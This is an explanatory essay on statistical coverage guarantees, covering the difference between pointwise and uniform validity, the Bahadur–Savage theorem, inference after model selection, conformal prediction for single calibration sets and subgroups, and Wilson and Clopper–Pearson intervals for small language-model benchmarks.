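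With five observations, the 95% interval contains the true mean 83% of the time when the sample standard deviation is half the true one, and 99.5% of the time when the two are equal. But the user doesn't know the true standard deviation, so they cannot tell whether a particular interval is unusually narrow. No method of using the width alone to forecast whether the interval contains the mean is best in every case, so the user can still fall back on 95%.

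The tester can apply the same rule to the benchmark. If the model answers ten out of ten questions correctly, the standard "95%" interval shrinks to the single point 1. The tester should then forecast a probability of 0 that the interval contains θ, assuming only that the model is not perfect. No such refinement exists for the Clopper–Pearson interval from 88 right answers out of 100, so a tester without a prior can only forecast that it contains θ with a probability of at least 95%, as the method guarantees. If earlier versions of the model never scored above 0.75 on similar questions, the tester has reason to forecast a lower probability, but needs a prior to determine how much lower.

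## Does the sample size needed depend on what is unknown?

The coverage of the standard interval tends to 95% as the number of questions grows, for every accuracy strictly between 0 and 1. But the number of questions needed to get close to 95% depends on the accuracy, which is what the tester is trying to measure. Supporters of limit theorems see this as something to check by simulation, while those who insist on finite-sample guarantees see it as a reason not to trust the limit.

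### Pointwise and uniform validity

A method with a nominal level of 95% can have a valid limit in two senses:

- **Pointwise:** for every distribution and every tolerance ε, there is a sample size N such that the coverage is at least 95% − ε whenever n is above N.
- **Uniform:** for every tolerance ε, there is a sample size N such that, for every distribution, the coverage is at least 95% − ε whenever n is above N.

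Pointwise and uniform validity differ only in that pointwise validity allows a different sample size N for each distribution, while uniform validity requires one N that works for all of them. A method can therefore be pointwise valid without being uniformly valid.

The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* point out that, with only a pointwise limit, at every n, even ten billion, there may be some distribution for which the method is far from its nominal level. Uniform validity rules this out once n reaches some N. It is still weaker than a finite-sample guarantee, because coverage can be too low below N and the theorem need not give N.

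### A model that is almost never wrong

For every benchmark of n ≥ 20 questions, there is an accuracy at which the standard "95%" interval has coverage below 65%. Suppose a model's accuracy is 1 − 1/n, so that it makes one mistake on average. It answers every question correctly with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 0.36 for n = 20 and rises towards 1/e, or 0.368, as n grows. After a perfect score, the interval shrinks to the single point 1 and misses the true accuracy.

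Coverage is worse at other accuracies. A model with accuracy 0.95^(1/n) gets a perfect score on 95% of benchmarks of n questions, so the interval's coverage is 5%. With 100 questions, that accuracy is 0.9995. The table shows exact coverage.

| Questions n | Accuracy fixed at 0.99 | Accuracy 1 − 1/n | Accuracy 0.95^(1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 63.9% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 5.0% |
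| 1,000 | 92.7% | 63.2% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 63.2% | 5.0% |

In the fixed-accuracy column, coverage rises towards 95%, as the limit theorem implies. It does not rise in the other two columns, because there the accuracy moves closer to 1 as the benchmark grows. Coverage can reach 95% only if the chance of a perfect score is at most 5%, which requires about 3/(1 − θ) questions when the accuracy is θ. That is 300 questions for an accuracy of 0.99 and 3,000 for 0.999.

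The bootstrap does not help, because after a perfect score every dataset drawn from the fitted model is also perfect. Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap*, use this example to show that the worst-case coverage of a bootstrap interval for a proportion θ is zero at every n. They also show that the bootstrap is uniformly valid if θ stays between δ and 1 − δ for some fixed δ above zero.

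The tester with 88 right answers out of 100 need not worry much about accuracies near 1, because a model with accuracy 0.99 would score 88 or less with probability below one in a billion. The data can rule out these accuracies because θ determines the whole distribution of yes/no marks. A tester who gets a perfect score can switch to the Clopper–Pearson interval, though it is simpler to use it from the start. With other kinds of data, the sample may give no sign of a problem.

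### Small profits and rare losses

The t-test is the standard interval used as a test. With its one-sided 5% version, one concludes that a mean is above zero if the sample average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For any distribution with mean zero and finite variance, the probability of wrongly reaching this conclusion tends to 5% as the sample grows.

*Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* gives a counterexample for every sample size. Suppose a trading strategy has a 1 in 950 chance each day of losing $949, and otherwise earns $1. Its average profit is zero. But the probability of 100 days without a loss is (949/950)¹⁰⁰, or 90%. Every profit is then $1 and the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the t-test wrongly indicates that the strategy makes money. With 100 days of data, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% is therefore wrong at least 90% of the time.

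More data does not remove the problem, because there is always a strategy with rarer losses. For n days of data and any error rate c below 1, a strategy with a daily loss probability of 1 − c^(1/n) makes the test wrong with probability at least c. With a million days of data, a loss of about $9.5 million on one day in 9.5 million gives the same 90% error rate.

A hundred identical profits might make an analyst suspicious, so Canay (2021), in *Uniformity of the t-Test*, adds noise to the trading example. The daily profit can be uniformly distributed between $0.15 and $1.85. The data then look ordinary, but the t-test still rejects the true hypothesis at least 90% of the time.

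Canay also shows that the t-test's worst-case error rate is 100% at every n even if all observations are known to lie between −1 and 1. But Hoeffding's interval remains valid for bounded data. An analyst who knows that daily results lie between −$949 and $1 gets a half-width of about $129 from 100 days, so the interval easily includes zero. It is wide because 100 days without a loss provide very little evidence about an event that happens once in 950 days.

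Canay attributes the failure to skewness. The ratio ρ/σ³, which also controls the Berry–Esseen bound, is about 31 for the trading strategy and grows without limit as losses become rarer. But skewness can't be the whole explanation. Romano (2004) found in *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems* that the t-test is not uniformly valid even for symmetric distributions on a fixed bounded range.

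### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

A better test might be expected to avoid these errors. Bahadur and Savage proved in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956) that no test can, unless someone restricts the distributions in advance. Their theorem covers any class of distributions that satisfies three conditions:

1. Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
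2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
3. A mixture of two distributions in the class is also in the class.

If a test of the hypothesis "the mean is zero" has an error rate of at most 5% for every distribution in the class with mean zero, then its chance of detecting a nonzero mean is also at most 5%, whatever the true distribution and however large n is. The test is therefore no better at detecting a nonzero mean than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

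The proof constructs a distribution with mean zero that is almost impossible to tell apart from a given distribution with another mean. Suppose the given distribution has mean $1. A mixture that draws from it with probability 0.99999, and otherwise from a distribution with mean −$99,999, has mean zero. But a sample of 100 draws from the mixture comes entirely from the original distribution with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰, or 99.9%. If a test rejects "mean zero" with probability β under the original distribution, it rejects with probability at least 0.999β under the mixture, where the hypothesis is true. A test at the 5% level can reject a true hypothesis with probability at most 5%, so β is at most 5.005%. Making the second component rarer and its mean more extreme lowers this bound toward 5%.

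The theorem applies to confidence intervals too, because an interval can serve as a test that rejects every value outside it. An interval with at least 95% coverage for every distribution in the class must contain any given value, such as $1 million, at least 95% of the time, even when the true mean is $1.

The set of all distributions with finite variance is such a class, and so is the set of all distributions whose moments are all finite. The distributions of yes/no marks do not form one, because their means must lie between 0 and 1. This is why the Clopper–Pearson interval can exist, and why Hoeffding's interval can exist for any known range.

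The analyst cannot use the data to find out whether a restriction holds. Canay explains in *Intro to Uniformity* that the mean is very sensitive to the tails of a distribution, while one sample carries little information about them. Even the existence of a finite mean cannot be tested. For any distribution without a mean, some bounded range contains all n observations with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Cutting the distribution off at the ends of that range produces one that has a mean and generates practically the same samples. A test that rarely rejects when a mean exists will therefore rarely reject when none does.

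### Choosing a model with the same data

Researchers often use the data to choose a model and then compute confidence intervals as if they had fixed the model beforehand. Suppose an analyst estimates one effect, and the estimate is normally distributed around the true effect with standard error 1/√n. The analyst keeps the effect only if the estimate is more than √(ln n) standard errors from zero, the rule given by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a popular method of model selection. If the analyst drops the effect, they report it as exactly zero, and otherwise they report the usual 95% interval.

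As n grows, the probability that this rule picks the right model tends to 1, which is called consistency. For every fixed effect, the coverage tends to 95%, or to 100% if the effect is zero. The exact coverage at finite n is very different from these limits.

| n | No effect | Effect of 0.1 | Effect of one standard error, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 68% | 3% |
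| 10,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 0% |

In the last column, coverage falls as the sample size grows. With n = 10,000, the analyst keeps an effect only if its estimate is at least 3.03 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is one standard error, the analyst drops it 98% of the time and wrongly reports zero. In the other 2% of cases, the estimate is more than two standard errors from the true effect, so the interval misses it too.

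Jaroslav Hájek warned in 1971 that non-uniform limits can be especially misleading, because they may have features that are "not even approximately true for any finite n". In *Model Selection and Inference*, Leeb and Pötscher (2005) call it a myth that consistent model selection has no effect on later inference in large samples. The myth comes from holding the effect fixed while n grows, so any nonzero effect eventually becomes easy to detect. At any actual n, some effects are too small to detect reliably but large enough to affect the coverage of confidence intervals.

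Simulation, the usual remedy, can miss the problem. If the true effect is 0.1 and n = 100, the analyst drops the effect from the model 87% of the time. Coverage in data simulated from the resulting model is 97%, but the real coverage is 10%. Leeb and Pötscher also discuss an impossibility result about estimating the finite-sample distribution of estimates that follow model selection, so the difficulty is not limited to this form of simulation. The analyst could find the problem by simulating many possible effects, including small ones.

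Leeb, Pötscher and Kivaranovic (2018), in *Discussion on "Model Confidence Bounds for Variable Selection"*, examine a method that reports a range of models instead of a single one. They prove that for any fixed parameters the coverage tends to 100% if the selection rule is consistent, but the worst-case coverage tends to zero. They simulated samples of 300 observations with 15 candidate variables, six of which had a real effect, and tried eight sizes for the sixth effect. At a nominal level of 90%, the lowest coverage was 45% when variables were selected with BIC and 16% with SCAD. With AIC and the Lasso it was above 90%, though they caution that a wider search might have found lower values. For BIC they found coverage as low as 6% at other settings.

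An analyst who never drops the effect avoids these problems, and in the example above the usual interval has exactly 95% coverage at every n and for every effect. Dropping small effects gives a simpler model but makes a valid interval longer. Pötscher (2007), in *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large*, proved that if a selection method sets zero effects to exactly zero with probability tending to 1, intervals based on its estimates cannot keep both a worst-case coverage above zero and a length proportional to 1/√n.

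The conclusion also depends on what the interval is meant to cover. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) studies intervals for a quantity defined by whichever model the analyst selects, instead of the true parameter. Even intervals that ignore selection cover this quantity at a rate only moderately different from the nominal level. This result helps an analyst who wants to describe the selected model, but not one who wants to know the true effect.

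### Restrictions that make the limit uniform

Supporters of limit theorems reply that the worst cases come from extreme distributions, and that the t-test is uniformly valid once a mild condition excludes them. The condition, called uniform integrability, concerns the share of a distribution's variance that comes from values more than λ standard deviations from the mean. The largest such share in the class must tend to zero as λ grows. Canay gives a simpler sufficient condition, a single upper limit across the class on the average of (|X − μ|/σ)^(2+δ) for some δ above zero, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of X.

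The trading strategies violate the condition. A loss of $949 is about 31 standard deviations from the mean, and such losses account for 99.9% of the variance. Strategies with rarer losses have nearly all their variance even further from the mean, so no single λ works for all of them. The finite-sample method of Derumigny and colleagues does not cover them either, since the kurtosis of the strategy with the $949 loss is about 948, far above the suggested limit of 9.

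Canay proves the uniform result by contradiction. If it were false, then for infinitely many n there would be a distribution Pₙ in the class at which the error rate differed from 5% by more than some fixed amount. But under uniform integrability, the central limit theorem still holds when the distribution changes with n, so the error rate along the sequence P₁, P₂, … must tend to 5%. Because a uniform limit holds along every sequence of distributions in the class, the analyst doesn't have to justify choosing a particular infinite sequence.

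Romano and Shaikh give similar conditions for the bootstrap and for subsampling, which recomputes the estimate on many subsets of size b < n. For the mean, both methods are uniformly valid under uniform integrability. In general, subsampling requires the estimate's rescaled error to have nearly the same distribution at size b as at size n, for all distributions in the class at once. Romano and Shaikh prove that if this condition fails, the uniform guarantee also fails at some nominal level.

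The failure can affect only one end of an interval. Suppose a mean cannot be negative, so the analyst reports zero whenever the sample average is below zero. If the true mean is about one full-sample standard error above zero, it is negligible next to the noise in a much smaller subset. Estimates from the subsets therefore almost never fall noticeably below the true mean, so subsampling does not allow for the full-sample estimate being too low. Lower limits remain valid, but a nominal 95% upper limit can have coverage of only about 50% in large samples.

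### Where a restriction can come from

Once the two sides agree on a class of distributions, a theorem or a calculation shows whether the method is uniformly valid over it. They still need a reason to believe that the data come from that class, and the Bahadur–Savage theorem implies that this reason cannot come from the sample alone.

Assuming as little as possible makes intervals longer, even if the data turn out to be well behaved. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) considers an interval for samples with missing values that is valid for all distributions with a given limit on the variance. Its worst-case length is of the same order on data with very light tails as on the whole class. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) uses a construction similar to Bahadur and Savage's to show how long an interval must be. Two distributions with different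 means agree except on a rare event. With n = 100 and an error probability of 5%, that event has a probability of about 1.5%, so all 100 observations miss it about 22% of the time. Those samples cannot distinguish the two distributions, so a valid interval can't be much shorter than the distance between the two means.

Some restrictions follow from how the data arise. Yes/no marks and partial credit lie between 0 and 1, and a time limit on every task gives running times a maximum. For data between 0 and 1, *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites intervals by Romano and Wolf that are valid at every n and also efficient in the limit, so a guarantee at every n doesn't have to reduce precision in large samples.

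Other quantities have only one natural bound. An insurer's claims cannot be negative, which excludes the huge negative values in the Bahadur–Savage mixture. The insurer can therefore use the data to put a lower limit on the average claim, but not an upper limit, since an enormous claim may be too rare to have appeared yet. If the contracts cap each payment at $1 million, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid interval. Without a cap, any upper limit on the average depends on an assumption about claims larger than any on record, and the insurer has to justify that assumption from its knowledge of the risks it covers.

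## Does a finite-sample guarantee hold for one calibration set and one case?

Split conformal prediction does not require bounded data or limits on the tails. In the repair example, its intervals have 90% marginal coverage, which is an average over possible draws of both the 99 calibration repairs and the next repair. But a company that calibrates once and applies the same 25-minute margin for a year has one calibration set and many future repairs, and each customer cares about one particular repair. Coverage can be poor for the company's calibration set or for a particular kind of repair even though the average is 90%.

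### The coverage of one calibration set

After calibration, the threshold is fixed, and so is the share of future cases it covers. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) treats this share as random only across calibrations.

The distribution of coverage across calibration sets follows from ranks alone. Let F(s) be the probability that a new case scores at most s, which is the coverage of a threshold of s. If scores never tie, applying F to the n calibration scores gives n independent numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of these uniform numbers, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

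The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage given by the rank proof. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. Coverage is below 85% exactly when at least k of the n uniform numbers are below 0.85. With n = 10 and a 90% target, k is 10 and the threshold is the largest score, so coverage is below 85% when all ten numbers are below 0.85. This has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

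| Calibration cases n | Rank k of the threshold | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibrations exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | about one in a million | 88.4% |

The chance that coverage falls below 90% rises from 35% with 10 calibration cases to 48% with 1,000, because average coverage falls toward 90%. The shortfalls tend to be smaller with more cases, though, because the standard deviation of coverage drops from 8.3 percentage points to 0.9.

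The Beta distribution does not depend on the model or the data, but it requires independent draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that exchangeability is enough for marginal coverage but not for this result. Suppose someone shuffles a fixed list of 100 repairs, calibrates on the first 99 and predicts the last. The order is exchangeable, so marginal coverage holds. But the first 99 repairs determine the last, so the coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1. When scores are independent but can tie, the chance of low coverage is at most what the Beta distribution gives.

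### Ten tissue images

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured this spread on images of stained colon tissue. Each image shows one of nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. They trained a model on 10,000 images, split part of the remainder into separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 images, and used the rest to measure the coverage each calibration set produced.

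The average coverage was above the 90% target at every calibration set size, as the theorem requires. But coverage fell below 85% for 19% of the calibration sets with 10 images, and for almost none of those with 200. These results are close to the 19.7% and 1.5% that the Beta distribution predicts. They would have been much the same with any other model or kind of image, because only the ranks of the scores matter.

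Kladny and colleagues argue that people cite the marginal guarantee as if the size of the calibration set did not matter. A clinic that relies on it may calibrate on a handful of images and then use the result for years. Kladny and colleagues add that guarantees for a single calibration set exist, but are useful only when the set is very large. How large it must be depends on how much shortfall in coverage the clinic can accept. With 200 images, the clinic can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 86.4%, which may be enough for deciding which images a pathologist should look at first.

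### Bounds for one calibration set

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for split conformal prediction. With probability at least 1 − e^(−2nγ²) over calibration sets of n cases, coverage is at least 1 − α − γ. For 95% confidence that coverage is at least 1 − α − 0.02, e^(−2n × 0.0004) must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(20)/0.0008, or about 3,750. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, also gives a two-parameter bound of this kind.

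The Beta distribution gives the same assurance with about 650 cases. Vovk's simple formula requires more because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the variance of a fair coin, 0.25, while a 10% miss rate has a variance of only 0.09. With 200 cases, the formula guarantees only that the chance of coverage below 85% is at most 37%, while the actual chance is 1.5%. Vovk also gives a version based on exact binomial probabilities that cannot be improved when scores have no ties. The simple formula is useful for a quick estimate, but a user with a computer has no reason to collect the 3,750 cases it requires.

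A user can also ask for at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, which requires a higher threshold. With 50 cases, this means using the 49th smallest score instead of the 46th, which raises the average coverage to 96%. With 200 cases, it means using the 188th instead of the 181st, which raises the average to 93.5%. With fewer than 29 cases, no finite threshold is high enough, because even the largest of 28 scores has coverage below 90% with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%. Statisticians have studied such thresholds, called tolerance limits, since the 1940s.

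*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee about a single calibrated predictor, for engineers who replace slow simulations with fast models. An engineer may want to know the error in a predicted failure probability for one region of an aircraft, but slow simulations often produce few data points for any one region. The proposed guarantee approaches the standard one as the calibration set grows.

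Not every method with marginal coverage has such a bound. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) shows this for full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, which refits the model with each data point left out in turn. For any distribution with continuous inputs, the paper constructs a fitting algorithm that makes coverage almost zero for up to about a tenth of training sets when the target is 90%. The rest have coverage close to 100%, so the average is still 90%.

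The construction is artificial, and the theorem's formula for the share of bad training sets is above zero only when n exceeds about 38,000. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every algorithm, but it does not show that ordinary algorithms behave this way. Bian and Barber did find highly variable coverage in experiments with unstable algorithms, whose output changes a lot when a few data points change.

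### One patient

The guarantee also averages over new cases, so coverage can be poor for some of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, using intervals with 95% marginal coverage. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage overall, by being right more than 95% of the time for older patients. A young patient would want input-conditional coverage, which means a 95% chance that the interval is right for people with exactly the same age, history and symptoms.

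No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input for every distribution if the inputs are continuous, so that no exact combination repeats. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with a mixture much like the one in the Bahadur–Savage theorem. Suppose a method did have this guarantee. Take any patient x and any outcome y, even an absurd one such as a fall of 500 mmHg. Now change the population slightly, so that one case in a million is an exact copy of patient x with outcome y.

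In the changed population, patient x has a positive probability and always has outcome y, so the method must include y in the interval for x at least 90% of the time. But there is a 99.99% chance that 100 calibration cases from the changed population contain no copy of x, in which case they are indistinguishable from cases from the original population. The method must therefore include y at least 89.99% of the time in the original population too. Making the copies rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%. The same argument applies to every possible outcome, so the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

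This holds for every distribution with continuous inputs, including smooth and simple ones. A method that satisfied the requirement could do no better than a rule that ignores the data and returns all possible outcomes 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. For classification, Vovk's version implies that the sets contain at least 90% of the labels on average, which would be at least 8.1 of the nine types for the tissue images.

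The proof relies on distributions in which one patient differs completely from all similar patients. If nearby inputs have similar outcome distributions, a method can estimate coverage from neighbouring cases, and several methods achieve input-conditional coverage in the limit under such smoothness assumptions. But this guarantee is asymptotic again, so the user has to decide whether the assumption is reasonable and n is large enough.

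### Coverage for groups

A user who names the groups in advance can have a finite-sample guarantee for each. The simplest method sorts the calibration cases into groups and computes a threshold for each group. Vovk's motivating example is a method with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. Computing a separate threshold for each sex corrects this. The same method works for groups defined by the true label. A hospital can require that the sets contain the right answer for 90% of the images of each tissue type, including the cancerous ones.

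Each group then depends on its own small calibration set. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets a prediction set that contains every possible outcome. If a user divides 1,000 cases evenly among 20 groups, each group has 50 cases and an 11% chance of coverage below 85%. The chance that at least one group falls below 85% is about 91%, even though the guarantee holds for every group on average over calibrations.

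In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) allow the groups to overlap, so a patient can count both as a woman and as a person over 60. They also show that each group's coverage exceeds the target by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1) times the group's share of the population. With five groups and 1,000 calibration cases, a group that makes up a fifth of the population has between 90% and 92.5% coverage. A randomized version has exactly 90% coverage in every group.

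Barber and colleagues considered a more ambitious target, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to use a method with at least 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all its misses fall in one tenth of the population, the miss rate there is at most 5%. But 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals when errors are normal.

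Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better. When every input is different, one can always define a group by listing the inputs of the patients with the most extreme outcomes. Coverage for all groups therefore requires coverage for the tenth of patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict, so the intervals have to be wide for everyone. Barber and colleagues suggest requiring coverage only for groups of similar patients, which allows narrower intervals.

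### Coverage for most inputs

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, bounds the share of inputs that can have poor coverage when average coverage is good. The proof uses Markov's inequality. If the miss rate averages at most α over all inputs, then at most a share δ of inputs can have a miss rate above α/δ. With a 90% target and δ = 0.5, at least half of all inputs have coverage of 80% or more, because the average miss rate would exceed 10% if more than half had a miss rate above 20%.

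| Share of inputs | Coverage they are certain to have, 90% target |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 80% |
| At least 75% | 60% |
| At least 80% | 50% |
| At least 90% | 0% |

The bound needs no assumption about the distribution. It is consistent with the impossibility result because it allows a tenth of inputs to have no coverage. It also doesn't identify which inputs have good coverage. These figures are averages over calibration sets. For a single set of 1,000 cases, Colombo's corresponding bound gives a probability of about 49% that the set and a new case together give coverage of at least 70%.

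A second bound uses the variance of coverage across inputs, which the user has to estimate. Colombo estimated variances between 0.007 and 0.015 on four datasets at a 95% target. With a variance of 0.01, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 65% for 90% of inputs, compared with 50% from Markov's inequality. The estimates come from a few nearest neighbours of each case, so part of the variance is probably noise, which would make the bound looser than necessary. But the finite-sample version also requires a known limit on the estimation error, which Colombo concedes is not available without further assumptions.

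Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the input, average it over small neighbourhoods, and control the size of the resulting function, for example its root mean square. If the root mean square is at most 0.1, a miss rate of 30% or more can occur in at most one neighbourhood in nine, compared with one in three if only the ordinary average is limited to 0.1.

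Users can also check test data for uneven coverage, usually by comparing groups, but measured coverage in small groups varies by chance. If every group has a true coverage of 90% and contains 20 test cases, the measured coverage will be about 5 percentage points off on average. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, instead train a classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the outcome. If the classifier predicts better on unseen cases than a constant 90%, coverage must vary with the input. The improvement gives a lower bound on the unevenness, so a poor classifier can miss a problem.

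### How often the user recalibrates

Defenders of marginal coverage can reply that it is the right target for a single prediction. The user cannot tell whether the calibration set gave a threshold with high or low coverage, because that depends on the unknown distribution of scores. With 10 calibration cases, the next prediction set therefore has a 10/11 chance of containing the outcome, and the spread of the Beta distribution does not change this. The spread matters when the user keeps the same threshold, because all later predictions then depend on the same calibration set. If the first prediction set misses, the chance that the second also misses rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

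Over 100 predictions with that threshold, the chance of 20 or more misses is about 12%. If the user drew 10 new calibration cases for every prediction, the chance would be about 0.06%. The average number of misses is nine either way. Kladny and colleagues accept the marginal guarantee for a user who recalibrates before every prediction, but they consider this infeasible in a clinic, where experts have to label every image.

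Recalibration takes less work when outcomes become known without extra measurement. The repair company learns the true time at the end of each job and can add it to the calibration set before the next prediction. Vovk notes that the validity of conformal prediction is especially strong in this online setting. The rank of each new score among the earlier ones is independent of all previous ranks, so misses are independent across jobs, and the share of misses settles near 10% over a long run.

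A user who collects labels in small batches usually does better by keeping the old ones. After 100 batches of 10 cases, a user who calibrates on only the current batch still has a one in five chance of coverage below 85%, while a user who pools all 1,000 cases has almost no chance of it. Using only the current batch makes sense when the population has changed so much that old cases no longer resemble new ones.

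The choice between the two guarantees therefore depends on how often the user recalibrates and how large the calibration set is. Marginal coverage is enough for someone who recalibrates for each prediction, even with a small set. A hospital that calibrates once needs a guarantee that holds for its own calibration set. If 100 hospitals each calibrate on 10 images, average coverage is 91%, which may satisfy the company that sold them the software, but about 20 of the hospitals have coverage below 85%. With 1,000 images each, almost all of them would be within two percentage points of 90%, so the choice of guarantee would hardly matter.

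Neither remedy makes coverage equal across inputs. As the calibration set grows, the threshold converges to a single value for all patients, and those whose outcomes are harder to predict still get intervals that are too short. To protect them, the doctor has to specify the groups and find enough labelled cases in each. It takes about 650 cases in a group to be 95% confident that coverage there is at least 88%.

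## How large are the errors at the sample sizes people use?

The worst distributions can make a method fail at any sample size, but a tester with 100 questions also wants to know how large the error is for ordinary models. Researchers mostly study this by simulation.

### Benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions

Bowyer and colleagues simulated language-model benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of marks for each accuracy at each benchmark size. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval's coverage was also well below its nominal level.

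Most of the shortfall comes from scores of 0 and 100, where the standard interval shrinks to a point and misses the true accuracy. If accuracies are uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 2 datasets in 101 have one of these two scores. They account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 missing percentage points. The same exact calculation gives an average coverage of 77% for 10 questions and 50% for 3 questions, where half of all datasets have every answer right or every answer wrong.

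The interval can also extend past 1, as it does with 20 questions for scores of 17, 18 and 19. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition. Collapsing to a point is the more serious fault, because a tester can cut an interval off at 1 without changing its coverage.

Coverage averaged over uniformly distributed accuracies describes few actual models, and it hides how much lower coverage is for accuracies near 1. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with the accuracy fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 and got similar results. Anglin fixed the true proportion at six values from 0.5 to 0.95, with samples of 10 to 250, and found that the standard interval and the simplest bootstrap were the least accurate methods.

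Bowyer and colleagues accept the standard interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They don't give a sample size above which it is safe, because that depends on the context and is hard to determine in advance. They argue that testers gain nothing by relying on the large-sample approximation, since better methods are just as easy to apply and do no worse when n is large.

### The Wilson interval

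One of those better methods is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The standard interval uses a standard error computed at the estimate θ̂. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate θ implies, and keeps every θ for which

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

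(θ̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

For 88 right answers out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.802 to 0.930. The lower end is 7.8 points from the estimate and the upper end is 5.0 points from it. Each distance is 1.96 times the standard error calculated at that end, which is 4.0 points at 0.802 and 2.6 points at 0.930. Even a perfect score gives an interval with nonzero width. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by language models, reports [0.886, 1] for behavior that occurred in all 30 trials.

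The Wilson interval contains θ exactly when the average, rescaled with the true σ, lies within ±1.96. It therefore avoids the error from using σ̂ in place of σ, leaving only the error of the normal approximation. The table shows the exact coverage with 100 questions.

| True accuracy | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.879 | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| 0.880 | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.950 | 87.7% | 96.6% |

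The jump between the first two rows comes from a single score, 93 right answers, which has a probability of about 4%. The standard interval for that score starts just below 0.880, so it contains 0.880 but not 0.879. A tester who simulated only at the estimated accuracy of 0.88 would conclude that the standard interval works well.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did as well as the Wilson interval. The design partly guaranteed this result, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform prior, which ensures nominal coverage on average. They therefore repeated the simulation with accuracies concentrated around 0.50, 0.83 and 0.17. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide at small n, though less so as n grew.

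Neither the Bayesian nor the Wilson interval is guaranteed to reach its nominal coverage at every accuracy. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 0.998, the Bayesian interval contains the true accuracy only when all 100 answers are correct, which happens 82% of the time. The Wilson interval has 98% coverage at 0.998 but 84% at 0.9983. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids such dips by being wider.

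Guaranteed coverage requires wider intervals when the tester compares two models. The odds ratio measures how much better one model does than another, and an interval for it based on Fisher's exact test has at least its nominal coverage at any sample size. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this interval was infinitely wide for 43.5% of datasets with 3 questions, 17% with 10 and 1.9% with 100.

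### Questions that come in clusters

All these figures assume independent marks. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get all of them wrong. Suppose 100 questions cover 20 passages, five questions each, and marks on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent marks, so the standard interval should be 1.7 times as wide. Without a correction, its coverage is about 74%, or about 90% if the correlation is 0.1.

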